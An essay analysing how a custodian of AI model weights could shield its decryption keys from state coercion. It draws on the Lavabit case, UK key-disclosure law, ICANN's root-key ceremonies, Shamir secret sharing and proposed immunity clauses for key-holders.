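Lavabit encrypted its paying customers' stored email so that, in theory, only someone with the customer's password could read it. It also encrypted the traffic between its servers and its customers with SSL, a standard protocol for secure internet connections. The FBI mainly needed the SSL keys.

SSL uses pairs of keys. Judge Steven Agee's opinion deciding Lavabit's appeal, *In Re* (2014), compares the public key to a padlock that anyone can snap shut and the private key to the only key that opens it. Lavabit had just five pairs, one for each email protocol it supported, and all customers who used a protocol shared the same pair.

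Anyone who had the private keys and could tap the traffic could read what any customer sent or received, including passwords. A captured password would open that customer's stored messages too. The keys would also let their holder impersonate Lavabit's servers and, in some circumstances, decrypt traffic recorded earlier.

A custodian that encrypted several companies' model weights under one key would create the same problem, because an order about one model would expose them all. It could avoid this by using a separate key for each model.

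### The printout, the fine and the closure

Levison ignored the FBI's requests to talk, and on 9 July Judge Claude Hilton ordered him to appear in court and explain why he should not be held in contempt. Two days later prosecutors issued a subpoena that explicitly demanded the keys, but they later withdrew it.

On 13 July Levison offered to collect the account's metadata himself for $2,000 and deliver it at the end of the 60 days, or daily for another $1,500. Prosecutors refused because they wanted the data in real time. They also could not have checked its accuracy.

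Levison appeared in court in Virginia on 16 July without a lawyer. He agreed to let the FBI install its device but objected to surrendering the keys. The same day, Hilton issued a warrant for everything needed to decrypt the account's communications, "including encryption keys and SSL keys". The FBI installed the device, but without the keys it could not tell which encrypted traffic belonged to the target.

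On 1 August Hilton rejected Levison's motion to cancel the warrant and gave him until 5 p.m. the next day to hand over the keys. Shortly before the deadline, Levison delivered them on paper, as 11 pages of largely illegible characters in 4-point type. To use them, the FBI would have had to type in 2,560 characters without a mistake. On 5 August Hilton imposed a fine of $5,000 a day on Levison and Lavabit until they supplied the keys in electronic form. Levison left a disk at the FBI's Dallas office two days later and shut Lavabit down the same day.

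After Lavabit closed, its customers sent no new traffic for the FBI to read, although the keys could still decrypt anything the FBI had already intercepted. A custodian would gain much less by closing, because a host that had both the key and a copy of the encrypted weights could run the model whether or not the custodian still existed.

### The secrecy orders

The June orders forbade Lavabit to tell the customer about them. A similar order that came with the July warrant barred Lavabit from telling anyone except a lawyer, and only to get legal advice. The court reasoned that the target might otherwise flee, destroy evidence or warn others.

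Levison therefore could not tell his customers why he had closed the service. He appeared with his lawyer in Democracy Now!'s *Owner of Snowden’s Email Service on Why He Closed Lavabit* and said, "Unfortunately, I can't talk about it." The court unsealed many of the records that October, and the company that had certified Lavabit's keys then revoked them so that nobody would keep trusting them. But Hilton did not lift the last secrecy orders on Levison until 13 June 2016, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Lavabit*.

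A secrecy order could do more damage at a custodian, because it would give the host time to act before the key-holder's colleagues could respond. If they learned of the demand, they might be able to re-encrypt the weights under a new key before the host obtained a copy, or alert the companies and governments that relied on the custodian.

### Whether the demand was too broad

The government argued that a lawful order has to work in practice. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief of the United States* (2013), prosecutors wrote that an email company cannot defeat surveillance by withholding information about its systems, just as a business cannot stop a search by locking its front gate. They relied on a statute that requires providers to help with the "installation and operation" of devices that trace incoming messages. They promised that software would filter out other customers' data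 before any person saw it. They also blamed Levison for the breadth of the demand, because he had not written code to carry out the order himself in the five weeks before he closed the service, though he had estimated that this would take 20 to 40 hours.

Levison's lawyers argued that the demand affected far more people than its target. Lavabit's *In re* (2013), its opening brief on appeal, compares the demand to making a hotel hand over a master key to every room because the police are interested in one guest. Lavabit argued that the law required it only to help install the device, not to make it effective. It also argued that the keys were not evidence of any crime, and that searching everyone's traffic to find one person's amounted to a general warrant, which the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids.

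The government was right that a device that collects only unreadable data is useless, and Levison's delays had given it little reason to trust him to collect the data himself. But its promise to filter the traffic did not answer his main objection. The keys would still let the FBI read every customer's email, and customers could not check the filter because they were not allowed to know it existed. Hilton could have met most of both sides' concerns by ordering Levison to write the code and appointing an independent expert to verify the results.

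There may be no such compromise for model weights. The FBI wanted a small part of Lavabit's traffic, which someone could separate from the rest. A host that wanted to run a model would need all of its weights, so even a narrow order would require the custodian to give up the whole file.

### The ground on which Levison lost

On 16 April 2014 three appeal judges unanimously upheld the contempt finding because Levison had not challenged the legal basis of the 28 June metadata order before Judge Hilton. Just Security's *Fourth Circuit Upholds Contempt Against Lavabit* points out that the judges did not decide whether the government may demand a company's private keys.

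Levison's only objection to surrendering the keys under the metadata order was one sentence at the July hearing, when he said it would compromise all the secure communications on his network. Agee called this a "vague statement of personal preference". The appeals court rarely considers arguments that a party did not make at trial, and Lavabit had not tried to show the kind of plain error that might justify an exception. Because the metadata order was enough to support the contempt finding, the judges did not examine the warrant or the constitutional arguments.

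Agee made no allowance for the fact that Levison had sometimes lacked a lawyer. A key-holder could lose in the same way if she appeared in court three days after receiving an order and argued her objection without a lawyer. A custodian could reduce that risk by retaining a lawyer for each key-holder in advance and making sure the lawyer understands how the keys work.

### Key disclosure notices in the United Kingdom

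The American prosecutors had to argue that a general duty to provide technical assistance included a duty to surrender keys. In Britain, Part III of the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000* expressly allows the authorities to demand keys. Under Section 49, an official with the required permission, usually from a judge, can serve a notice on anyone reasonably believed to have the key to information that the authorities have lawfully obtained or are likely to obtain.

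A demand under Section 49 must be proportionate, and the authorities must have no other reasonably practicable way to get the information in readable form. The demand must also be necessary for national security, to prevent or detect crime, for the country's economic well-being, or for a public authority to carry out its legal duties or use its powers effectively. A government that wanted to run a powerful model could try to rely on national security or economic well-being. Parliament has since amended Section 49 to cover data that agencies obtain under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016.

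A person who has both the key and the encrypted information can normally comply by handing over the information in readable form and keeping the key. This would have suited Lavabit, but a custodian who did the same would still give up the weights. A key-holder who did not have the encrypted weights would have to surrender the key.

UK officials can also insist on the key when someone could have provided readable information instead, but Parliament requires them first to consider what else the key opens and how the demand would affect the holder's business. In the United States, Levison objected on both grounds. Judge Hilton rejected his objections and upheld the warrant, which he called "very narrow, specific". The appeal judges did not rule on them.

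Knowingly failing to comply is a crime, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison, or five if the case concerns national security or child indecency. A person has a defence if she could not reasonably have met the deadline and complied as soon as she could. If the evidence raises a doubt about whether she had the key, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that she did. In 2018 a court jailed Stephen Nicholson, a murder suspect, for 14 months for refusing to give the police his Facebook password.

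A notice may also require secrecy, and revealing it can lead to five years in prison. The recipient may still consult a lawyer. A person also has a defence if software automatically warned that a key was no longer secure and the person could not reasonably have stopped the warning. A custodian might benefit from such software, but only if the custodian had installed it before any notice arrived.

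The Act gives employees some protection. If the company or a colleague also has the key, officials must normally serve the notice on a director or another senior officer instead of a junior employee. But they can go straight to the employee if approaching her superiors would defeat the purpose of the notice. They might do so if they expected a director to move the weights abroad. If that notice also required secrecy, she would have to surrender the key without warning her employer.

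### Self-incrimination and other people's secrets

The privilege against self-incrimination lets people refuse to give evidence that could help convict them of a crime, but not evidence that would only harm someone else. Levison's lawyers told the appeal court that neither he nor Lavabit was suspected of any crime, and they did not rely on the privilege. A key-holder lawfully guarding a company's weights would usually be in the same position.

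The right against self-incrimination would give limited help even to an employee with reason to fear prosecution. In 1988 the US Supreme Court held that a person who keeps a company's records must produce them even if doing so might incriminate him. The employee would have a better argument if she had memorized the passphrase, because revealing it would be more like giving testimony. Prosecutors could overcome that argument by obtaining an order barring them from using her answer, or anything it led to, against her.

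English judges take a similarly narrow view of the privilege against self-incrimination. In 2008 the Court of Appeal compared an encryption key to the key to a locked drawer, which exists whatever its owner wants. The court accepted that the privilege might apply if merely knowing the key was incriminating, but still upheld the notices requiring disclosure in that case.

### An ordinary employee of a private custodian

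Levison could at least close his own company. In *Lavabit E-Mail Service Shut Down*, the security expert Bruce Schneier contrasts Levison's freedom with the position of a public corporation, which shareholders own. An employee has less freedom than Levison or a corporation. Even if she resigned, she would still know the passphrase, and a court could still order her to reveal it.

If her employer faced daily fines, it could instruct her to comply and dismiss her if she refused. If it wanted to resist, it could pay for her lawyer and perhaps her fines, but a secrecy order addressed to her alone might keep it from learning that she needed help.

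In the United States, she could also go to jail for refusing. A federal judge can jail a witness who disobeys such an order until she complies, generally for no more than 18 months. Francis Rawls, a former police sergeant under investigation, spent more than four years in custody for not unlocking two hard drives before an appeal court ruled in 2020 that this limit applied to him.

Splitting the key so that no one person could hand it over would make an order against her less useful. If she held the whole key, she would probably have to choose between surrendering it and going to prison, perhaps with only a lawyer to advise her.

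## The internet's root key and control shared among several people

Levison alone controlled Lavabit's keys, so a court had only one person to pressure. ICANN, a non-profit corporation in California that coordinates the internet's naming system, shares control of its most important key among its staff and 21 outside volunteers. An ICANN affiliate called PTI carries out the technical functions known as IANA, which include care of this key. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists the volunteers under 17 countries, including Chile and Zimbabwe.

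### What the root key signs

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into the numeric addresses that computers use. Its root is a directory of top-level domains, such as .org and .jp, and the servers that answer queries about them. Digital signatures let software check that nobody has altered an answer in transit. The signatures form a chain in which the root's key authenticates .org's key, and .org's key authenticates example.org's.

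Verisign, an American company, signs the directory itself with working keys. PTI holds the root key and uses it to sign Verisign's working keys, normally three months' worth at a time. Nobody who helps control one company's key may help control the other's, according to PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025).

A thief with the root key could sign a false directory and, by also intercepting a victim's traffic, send the victim to a fake website. But the root key only signs data and does not encrypt it, so PTI can limit the damage from a theft by replacing the key. A custodian of AI model weights could not limit the damage by replacing a stolen key if the thief also had the encrypted file.

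### Modules, sites and ceremonies

PTI keeps the root key inside hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that use a key without revealing it. The modules never connect to a network and can destroy the key if they detect tampering, as a serving volunteer explains in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025). The key leaves a module only in encrypted form, for backup or for transfer to another module.

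PTI has two sites for this work. Filip (2023), in *Root Zone KSK ceremony*, locates them in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. Each site has its own seven volunteers, called crypto officers, and PTI's rules require at least seven people to operate a module there:

- A ceremony administrator and an internal witness enter the safe room together.
- Two safe controllers each open one of two safes. One safe contains the modules and the other contains the cards that activate them.
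- Three of the site's seven officers unlock their deposit boxes inside the second safe and insert their cards into the module.

The first four are staff. The officers must be independent of PTI, ICANN and Verisign. Each officer takes home only the metal key to a deposit box, while the card stays at the site. The cards may also need a PIN, but it adds no protection, because all the cards share the same one and IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) prints it.

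PTI normally holds four signing ceremonies a year, alternating between the sites. A typical ceremony follows a script and takes three to four hours, and PTI films it. An outside auditor attends, and members of the public and the press may watch, according to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*. The officers also act as witnesses and afterwards tell their own technical communities whether the staff followed the rules.

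Another seven volunteers, the recovery key share holders, can help restore the root key if every module fails. PTI keeps encrypted backups of the root key at both sites, and it has split the key that decrypts them into seven shares, any five of which can rebuild it. The recovery holders keep their shares on smart cards outside the sites. IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives* suggests a deposit box at a local bank. Each year, every holder sends PTI a photograph of their card beside a secret phrase from PTI, to prove they still have the card. If the holders lose more than one share, PTI plans to split the key again.

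### How to split a key

In 1979, the Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known method for splitting a key. The method relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The person splitting the secret picks a random number, say 5, and uses the line y = 7 + 5x. In every calculation, only the remainder after division by a prime number, here 11, is kept.

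| Holder | x | 7 + 5x | Share (remainder after division by 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 17 | 6 |
| Third | 3 | 22 | 0 |

The secret is the height of the line at x = 0, a point that nobody receives. The first two holders can see that the line rises by 5 from one share to the next, so they subtract 5 from the first share and get 1 − 5 = −4. This is the same as 7 in this arithmetic because −4 + 11 = 7.

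One holder alone learns nothing about the secret. The first holder knows that the line passes through 1 at x = 1, but each of the eleven possible secrets has exactly one line that does so. Since the slope was random, all eleven secrets remain equally likely.

A higher threshold needs a curve with more terms. For a threshold of k, the formula is y = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹, where s is the secret and the other coefficients are random. Any k points determine the curve, but k − 1 points leave every value of s possible. For a real key, the prime must be larger than the key, so it usually has dozens of digits.

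### Rebuilding the key or decrypting jointly

In PTI's recovery procedure, five holders bring their cards to one site, where a module reassembles the key that opens the backups. The module is meant to keep that key from the people in the room. If the holders used an ordinary computer instead, whoever controlled it could copy the key and use it again without them.

In joint decryption, also called threshold decryption, each holder uses her own share of the key to calculate a partial result. Anyone with k partial results can combine them to decrypt the message, and nobody ever assembles the key.

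To see how this works with the shares above, suppose that opening a message means raising 4 to the power of the secret and keeping the remainder after division by 23. Someone who knew the secret, 7, would calculate 4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves 8. The first holder, whose share is 1, calculates 4¹ and publishes 4. The second, whose share is 6, calculates 4⁶ = 4,096 and publishes the remainder, 2. The secret equals twice the first share minus the second, so anyone can combine the results by squaring the first and dividing by the second: 4² ÷ 2 = 8. (Twice the first share minus the second is −4, which is equivalent to 7 here because the powers of 4 repeat every 11 steps.) This opens the message without either holder learning the secret. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can work backwards from a partial result to a share.

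Each module holds the whole root key that is in daily use, and the officers' cards only switch the module on, so this arrangement uses neither method.

Joint decryption would suit a custodian whose key-holders live in different countries, because they could take part from home. It is too slow for a very large file, so the holders would use it to unlock a short file key, which a computer would then use to decrypt the weights. After a release, the long-term key would still be protected, but whoever controlled that computer could copy the weights.

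### The arithmetic of forced opening and blocking

Suppose that n people hold shares, any k of them can open the file, and a government controls r of them, meaning that it can make those r people use their shares or stop them from doing so.

The government can force an opening if it controls at least k holders (r ≥ k). It can block an opening if fewer than k holders are outside its control (n − r ≤ k − 1), which is the same as r ≥ n − k + 1. It can therefore do neither only if r is at most k − 1 and at most n − k.

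| Rule | Holders needed to force an opening | Holders needed to block one | Largest number it can control without being able to do either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 (PTI's officers at each site) | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 of 7 (PTI's recovery holders) | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 of 7 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The limits k − 1 and n − k always add up to n − 1, so when the threshold rises by one, forcing takes one more holder and blocking one fewer. With an odd number of holders, the two limits are equal when the threshold is just above half, as in 4 of 7 or 5 of 9. A custodian can improve protection against both threats at once only by adding holders.

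A low threshold makes sense for PTI's officers because they have to meet regularly. Root signatures expire, and lookups would eventually fail without new ones. The recovery holders should almost never need to meet, so a high threshold causes little inconvenience, and it makes it harder for a thief to rebuild their key and open the backups.

A holder's absence through illness or travel problems also helps a government that wants to block an opening. Under a 5-of-9 rule, a government that controls four holders can't block the opening on its own, but it can if a fifth holder is in hospital. PTI tries to have at least four officers at each ceremony for this reason, although it needs only three.

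Where the holders are matters as much as their nationality. One American is listed among the seven officers for Virginia, none among the seven for California, and two among the seven recovery holders, so the United States is within the limit of two in every group. But to use the root key under the normal rules, at least three officers have to travel to an American site, where the United States has enough of them within reach to force an opening. It could also block a ceremony by refusing entry to foreign officers. IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* requires the volunteers to keep valid travel papers, including an American visa if they need one, because an emergency ceremony may take place 48 to 72 hours after PTI announces it.

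Any scheme that gathers its holders in one place has this weakness. Joint decryption avoids it if the holders stay in different countries.

### A stuck safe and a pandemic

In February 2020 a faulty lock on a safe in El Segundo delayed a ceremony by four days, until locksmiths opened the safe. Until then, PTI could not have signed anything even if all the volunteers had been present and willing.

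The pandemic was a harder test because the officers could not travel. On 7 April 2020 PTI added a procedure for signing further ahead than usual. At a ceremony on 23 April, its staff signed nine months of Verisign's keys instead of the usual three, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*. The officers watched remotely, having sent their metal keys ahead so that staff could open the deposit boxes. PTI again signed nine months of keys in February 2021 and held the next ceremony in October. ICANN later confirmed that the pandemic had forced it to hold ceremonies with remote attendance only.

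PTI kept the root working throughout and let outsiders watch. But the episode showed that its staff could use the key with no officer in the room. A government that controlled the staff could do the same if it had the officers' metal keys or drilled out the locks.

### Pressure on the organization

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) allows staff to drill open the deposit boxes on camera and use the cards inside if the officers can't come and the signatures are about to expire. The three-of-seven rule therefore restrains PTI only while PTI follows its own procedures. A committee of PTI and ICANN representatives can also amend the practice statement with immediate effect.

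Both organizations are American, so a US court could order them to use the key. A secrecy order might stop PTI from telling the volunteer officers, who would probably find the damaged boxes at the next ceremony at that site, normally about six months later. The officers make misuse harder to hide, but they can't prevent it if the organization itself gives in to pressure.

PTI has a good reason for allowing staff to override the officers. Each root signature is valid for at most 21 days, and Verisign may have only 33 days' worth in reserve when PTI discovers a problem. A custodian could more easily let a release wait, so it could leave the activation cards with key-holders abroad and give its staff no way to bypass them. But then, under a 5-of-9 rule, losing just five shares would make the weights permanently unreadable.

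*Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, a US Commerce Department diagram archived in 2008, shows an alternative design for the root in which two or more organizations each hold a share of the root key itself. Under that design, an order to one organization could not have forced a signature if signing required at least two shares and the other organizations were beyond the same court's reach. A custodian could similarly spread shares of the key to its weights among several states.

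### Seizure of both sites

With two sites, PTI can continue after a fire or an earthquake at one of them. But both sites are in the United States, and each has modules, activation cards and encrypted backups. If the US government seized both, the recovery holders could still rebuild the key that decrypts the backups but would have no backup to decrypt.

If PTI loses both sites, it plans to create a temporary root key in another module elsewhere. It aims to publish a replacement within 48 hours of an emergency. If it has lost the old key, operators of the servers that check signatures then have at least 30 days to install the new one, and any server without it will stop working. A planned change takes much longer. PTI generated the present root key in April 2024 and began signing with it on 11 October 2026. ICANN considered the change complete but was looking into reports that it had affected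 some systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026).

After a seizure, a custodian could not regain access to the encrypted weights by creating a new key, because a new key would not decrypt them. It would need to have already stored copies of the weights, and enough key shares to decrypt them, outside the host state.

### Collusion

PTI estimates that the chance of finding enough dishonest people to use or restore the key is less than one in a million, assuming 5 per cent of the people in trusted roles are dishonest. The calculation treats each person's dishonesty as independent of everyone else's. That assumption is reasonable for bribery or personal greed, but a government that pressures PTI can reach all four staff members in a ceremony at once.

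If all four staff members cooperate, the remaining barrier is the need for three of the seven officers. At the same 5 per cent rate, the chance that at least three of the seven are dishonest is about 0.4 per cent, or one in 270. That is small, but thousands of times larger than PTI's one in a million. PTI's figure also leaves out drilling, which needs no dishonest officers.

A custodian could reduce the risk by choosing key-holders with different employers and governments, so that one bribe, threat or order would not reach several of them. PTI partly does this by excluding people affiliated with the organizations that manage the root and seeking geographic diversity.

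### Volunteers without immunity

Neither PTI's staff nor its volunteers have functional immunity for this work. ICANN is a private corporation, not a treaty organization, and the General Convention does not cover it. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* describes the volunteers as unpaid. They pass a background check, sign an agreement and can claim travel costs and a stipend. If a court ordered a volunteer to surrender a card or a metal key, she would have only the ordinary defences of local law, as Levison did. IANA publishes the volunteers' names and countries, so a government knows whom to approach.

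Sharing control still gives most of the volunteers some practical protection. If police in Brazil seized the Brazilian officer's metal key, it would open one deposit box in a guarded room in California. A foreign government gains almost nothing by coercing a single volunteer, so it has little reason to try. The United States has more to gain from pressure, but it can pressure PTI and its staff instead.

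## Whether immunity could protect the people who hold keys to AI weights

The volunteers who help guard the internet's root key have no immunity. But if states ever set up a custodian for AI model weights, they could grant its staff immunity by treaty.

### What has been proposed

The most concrete plan is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note its author describes as work in progress. It sketches a treaty organization that would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. If it is technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, and two thirds of the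 founders would have to agree to decrypt them.

The aim is to stop the United States, which would host half the project's computing power, from seizing the data centres and keeping the finished model. *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (MacAskill, 2026), a reposting of the same note, suggests in a footnote using Shamir's method for the split. Each Shamir share is as large as the secret, so the founders would do better to split a short decryption key than the weights.

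Opening the weights would take two thirds of the nine founders, so any six could open them and any four could block an opening. The five English-speaking allies could block an opening together but would need a sixth founder to open the weights. The other four founders could also block an opening together. The United States would have one share, like every other founder, so it could neither open the weights nor block an opening alone.

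The voting rules would give the United States more power than its share of the key would. A release would need two thirds of the votes as well as two thirds of the founders, and the United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, so no release could pass without it. But six other founders with a copy of the encrypted file could still decrypt it in breach of the treaty.

Under this plan, the people who hold the shares would work for their governments. A German civil servant who kept Germany's share in Berlin would not be an international official and would have no immunity against Germany. She would not need any, because Germany would have the right to use or withhold the share. The American police could not reach her in Berlin. If Germany posted her to its embassy in Washington, she could have diplomatic immunity, although the United States could expel her. The draft treaty in the note's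 appendix has no article on immunity, but this matters less if states hold the shares than it would if a custodian's staff held them.

Immunity matters more in designs that give the keys to an international body. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes AI chips that encrypt weights during training, with a central or multilateral body controlling the decryption keys. That body would need staff to look after the keys, and those staff would live in some state's territory.

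### Whether a key is an archive, an asset or official knowledge

A custodian might keep a key as a file on a server, put a share of it on a smart card, or have someone memorize a passphrase. The General Convention mentions none of these. The best guide to how the Convention might apply to them is a 2022 agreement between Luxembourg and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which handles sensitive data about people in wars.

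Raab-Gray and Marelli (2025), in *Inviolability in the digital era*, explain the terms of the ICRC's agreement with Luxembourg. Documents, data, software and servers all count as archives if the ICRC owns, uses or holds them, wherever they are. Luxembourg may not interfere with them, even "by cyber means", which would rule out hacking a server to copy a key. Both writers work for the ICRC and favour a broad reading, but they can point to similar practice at the United Nations. The agreement does not name keys, but a key file or a smart card would easily fit its definition of archives.

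Raab-Gray and Marelli also support a test proposed by Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias, under which an organization controls data if it can access, change, delete or transfer them, even if a supplier can too. This test fits badly with good key management. If only one person can unlock a card, the custodian cannot read or change the share on it, and a host could argue that the share belongs to that person. The custodian's answer is that she holds it as its agent, which would be easier to prove if the custodian owned the card and could cancel the share.

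The card should also be recognizable as the organization's property. The Lieber Institute's *Hacking International Organizations* suggests that such property must presumably be identifiable to be protected. A labelled card would meet that condition, but a share saved on the key-holder's own phone might not.

If a key is an asset, Section 3 protects it from search and confiscation. Some scholars limit assets to things of economic value that someone can own, and it is doubtful that anyone can own a key, which is a random number. Raab-Gray and Marelli would include whatever the organization controls. CKN, a Dutch research network on China, summarizes a 2023 study in *The Legal Protection of International Organisations' Data* (2026). The summary also treats all United Nations data as property and assets, including data stored in China, but it recommends that China and the United Nations agree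 on this expressly, which suggests that the general rule may not be enough in practice.

A memorized passphrase would have to count as official knowledge, because it is neither a document nor a thing. Under the ICRC agreement, which is a useful model, contractors and their employees cannot be made to disclose what they learned while working for the ICRC, whether they wrote it down or remember it. The General Convention has no such clause for suppliers' staff, so a technician from a security company might have to answer questions that the custodian's own engineer could refuse.

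If a custodian has a choice, it should rely on the protection of archives, because that protection does not require proof that anyone acted in an official capacity.

### Whether refusing to hand over a key is an official act

Section 18(a) covers only official acts. A host state could argue that refusing to hand over a key is a failure to act, and that an official who disobeys a court order does so as a private person, like a driver who ignores a parking fine.

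The custodian has the better argument, because keeping the key secret is her job, and if her employer has told her to refuse, the refusal is the employer's decision. If she works for the United Nations, Article 100 of the Charter also forbids her to take instructions from any government. The Secretary-General could certify that her refusal was an official act, and under the Cumaraswamy opinion a national court could disagree only for the most compelling reasons.

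But a key-holder's refusal would not be official if the custodian's board had approved a release and she withheld her share because she disliked the decision. She would then be defying her employer as well as the host. The custodian should therefore give every key-holder a written instruction, dated before any dispute, not to reveal her share to anyone and to use it only when the board has confirmed a decision.

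### One key-holder under pressure

Suppose the custodian belongs to the United Nations, and an engineer on its staff holds one of nine shares of the decryption key, any six of which are enough to decrypt the weights. She is a foreign national of ordinary rank who lives in the host state with her husband and daughter. The host state has joined the General Convention without reservations.

A production order for her smart card should fail under the Canadian ruling on the World Bank's archives, although other countries' judges need not follow it. The greater risk is that the host could order somebody else, such as a cloud company storing a backup of her share, to hand it over and keep quiet. Raab-Gray and Marelli point out that some states have also agreed to let each other demand data directly from companies. The officials who make these demands may not know about immunities. An organization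 cannot object to an order it doesn't know about, and Lavabit's customers were unaware for weeks of an order to that company.

If a court subpoenaed a key holder to reveal a passphrase, the Canadian ruling would excuse her from appearing, but the middle opinion in Keeney's case would not. The General Convention does not settle which approach a host must take.

The host might then prosecute her for refusing, or fine her for contempt. Section 18(a) should bar both if she refused in her official capacity. But the penalties could begin before the courts decide whether she is immune. Levison faced daily fines four days after the judge rejected his objections, while Cumaraswamy waited years for the Malaysian courts to accept his immunity.

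An arrest on an unrelated charge, such as stealing from a shop, would be harder to challenge because of the gap in Section 18. Her smart card would remain inviolable even if the arrest was lawful, so the police would have to return it unread. This protection might help little in practice, since the Turkish police took Akay's computers when they arrested him.

A charge of espionage would test the boundary between her job and a private crime. According to CCDCOE's *Diplomatic and consular law*, Austria, which hosts several international organizations, maintains that their officials must not engage in unlawful surveillance or espionage there. Section 18(a) should protect her if the prosecutor accused her only of sending her part of a decryption abroad on the board's instructions, because that is her job. It would not protect her if he claimed that she had also given a foreign intelligence service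 a copy of the weights. A government or armed group can easily make official work look like spying, as the cases of the Houthis' prisoners and the OSCE monitors show.

The host could also refuse to renew her visa, as Israel did with Whittall, and the law does not clearly forbid it. A refusal would do less harm than an arrest because she would still be free and could use her share from another country, if the custodian's system allowed it.

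Sanctions would more likely come from another powerful state. A key holder could argue that a freeze on her savings was legal process over her official acts, and so barred by her immunity, but no international court has decided the point. The sanctions on Albanese and the ICC judges show that a bank may close an official's account whether or not immunity applies.

The law would protect her least against threats to her family. The General Convention exempts her husband and dependent relatives from immigration restrictions and helps them leave in an international crisis, but only the families of the most senior officials have immunity from arrest or prosecution. The host would break its promise not to influence United Nations staff if it pressured her through her family. But if a police officer quietly warned her husband about his job, she could not claim immunity, because there would be no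 legal proceeding in which to claim it. Mazilu complained of pressure on his family, and the Court's opinion gave them no remedy.

### Clauses for a host agreement

Estonia faced similar doubts when it decided to keep copies of its government's data in Luxembourg. Laura Kask, an Estonian legal adviser, explains in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* that her country did not want to be the first to ask a court whether the Vienna Convention, the main treaty on diplomats, covered such an arrangement. The two states therefore signed their own agreement, which appears in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi No 7185* (2017), a bill in Luxembourg's parliament. The agreement makes the data and the server room inviolable, but the Luxembourg government's memorandum confirms that it gives no immunity to any individual.

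A custodian would need to protect people as well as machines. It could ask its host to accept six clauses:

1. The host will not arrest or detain a key-holder, or search her home or devices, on any charge, unless the custodian has waived her immunity.
2. Key-holders who are the host's own citizens or permanent residents have the same protection as foreigners.
3. Keys, key shares and passphrases are the custodian's archives in any form, including a person's memory. No authority may order anyone to reveal or use one, or to say who holds one. This also covers suppliers' staff.
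4. Only the custodian's board may waive a key-holder's immunity. It must do so in writing, for a named charge, and with the consent of two thirds of the member states other than the host. A waiver never allows a demand for a key.
5. Three arbitrators, whom both sides have appointed in advance, will decide any dispute within ten days. Their decision is final and binding, and the host will suspend its action in the meantime.
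6. A key-holder and her family may enter and leave at any time. If the host objects to her, the objection takes effect only when her replacement has a working share.

States have already accepted much of this for inspectors who visit chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives them a diplomat's protection from arrest and exemption from testifying, protects their living quarters and papers, and requires any waiver to be express. But the full protection lasts only from an inspector's arrival to her departure, and a government would find it harder to promise the same to someone who might live in the country for twenty years.

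One possible compromise is to apply the rule for consuls, whom a host may arrest before trial only for a grave crime and on a judge's decision. The custodian would have to exclude espionage, treason and official secrets offences from the grave-crime exception. Otherwise the host could still arrest key-holders on the charges they have most reason to fear.

The chemical weapons annex lets the Director-General of the inspectors' organization waive an inspector's immunity without anyone else's approval. The head of a custodian might live in the host state and face the same threats as the staff, so it would be safer to require a vote by several governments to waive immunity.

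Ordinary arbitration would be too slow for a custodian who has a release due on Thursday and needs arbitrators who can begin work that day. Under the agreement in the Chambre des Députés' bill, Estonia and Luxembourg each have two months to name an arbitrator. After three months, either can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to make any missing appointments. The tribunal has no deadline for its decision.

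The annex is also a useful model for the sixth clause. States must issue inspectors visas within 30 days, and the visas must be valid for at least two years. A state may object to an inspector at any time without giving a reason, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days. After receiving notice of an inspection, the state may not try to remove anyone named on the team. A custodian could ask for the same rule to apply once it has announced a release. It could give the arbitrators a sealed list of the participants so that the host doesn't learn whom to pressure.

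### Staffing and technical measures

Akay's imprisonment shows that a host may break even a clear promise, so the custodian should arrange the keys to allow for this. In the example with nine key holders and a threshold of six, each clause has a matching practical measure.

| Clause | Practical measure | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| No arrest | No more than three key-holders live in any one state | Allied governments could act together |
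| Citizens included | A state's citizens count towards its three, wherever they live | Excludes some good candidates |
| No forced disclosure | A smart card calculates the holder's part of a decryption without revealing her share | The host could force her to use the card |
| Controlled waiver | Cards work only on a request that the board has digitally signed | The board needs secure keys of its own |
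| Fast arbitration | Cards wait ten days before they respond to a request | Urgent releases take longer too |
| Free departure | Key-holders can take part from any member state | Their equipment may be easier to steal while they travel |

A single government could reach at most three key holders, and blocking a release takes four. Detaining those three would therefore not stop a release unless another holder happened to be unavailable.

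If the police detain a key-holder, the custodian can make her share useless, even if they have already copied it, because the other holders can change theirs. The earlier example of a split key used the line y = 7 + 5x, with the secret at x = 0 and only remainders after division by 11. The first, second and third holders' shares were 1, 6 and 0.

Suppose the police take the first share. The other two holders add a random line that is zero at x = 0, say y = 3x, to the old one, which gives them points on the new line y = 7 + 8x. The secret is still 7, so the encrypted file does not change. The second holder's new share is 7 + 16 = 23, which leaves a remainder of 1, and the third's is 7 + 24 = 31, which leaves 9. If the police later obtain the second holder's new share, they will have two points of height 1. The line through them is flat, so the police will calculate the secret as 1 instead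 of 7.

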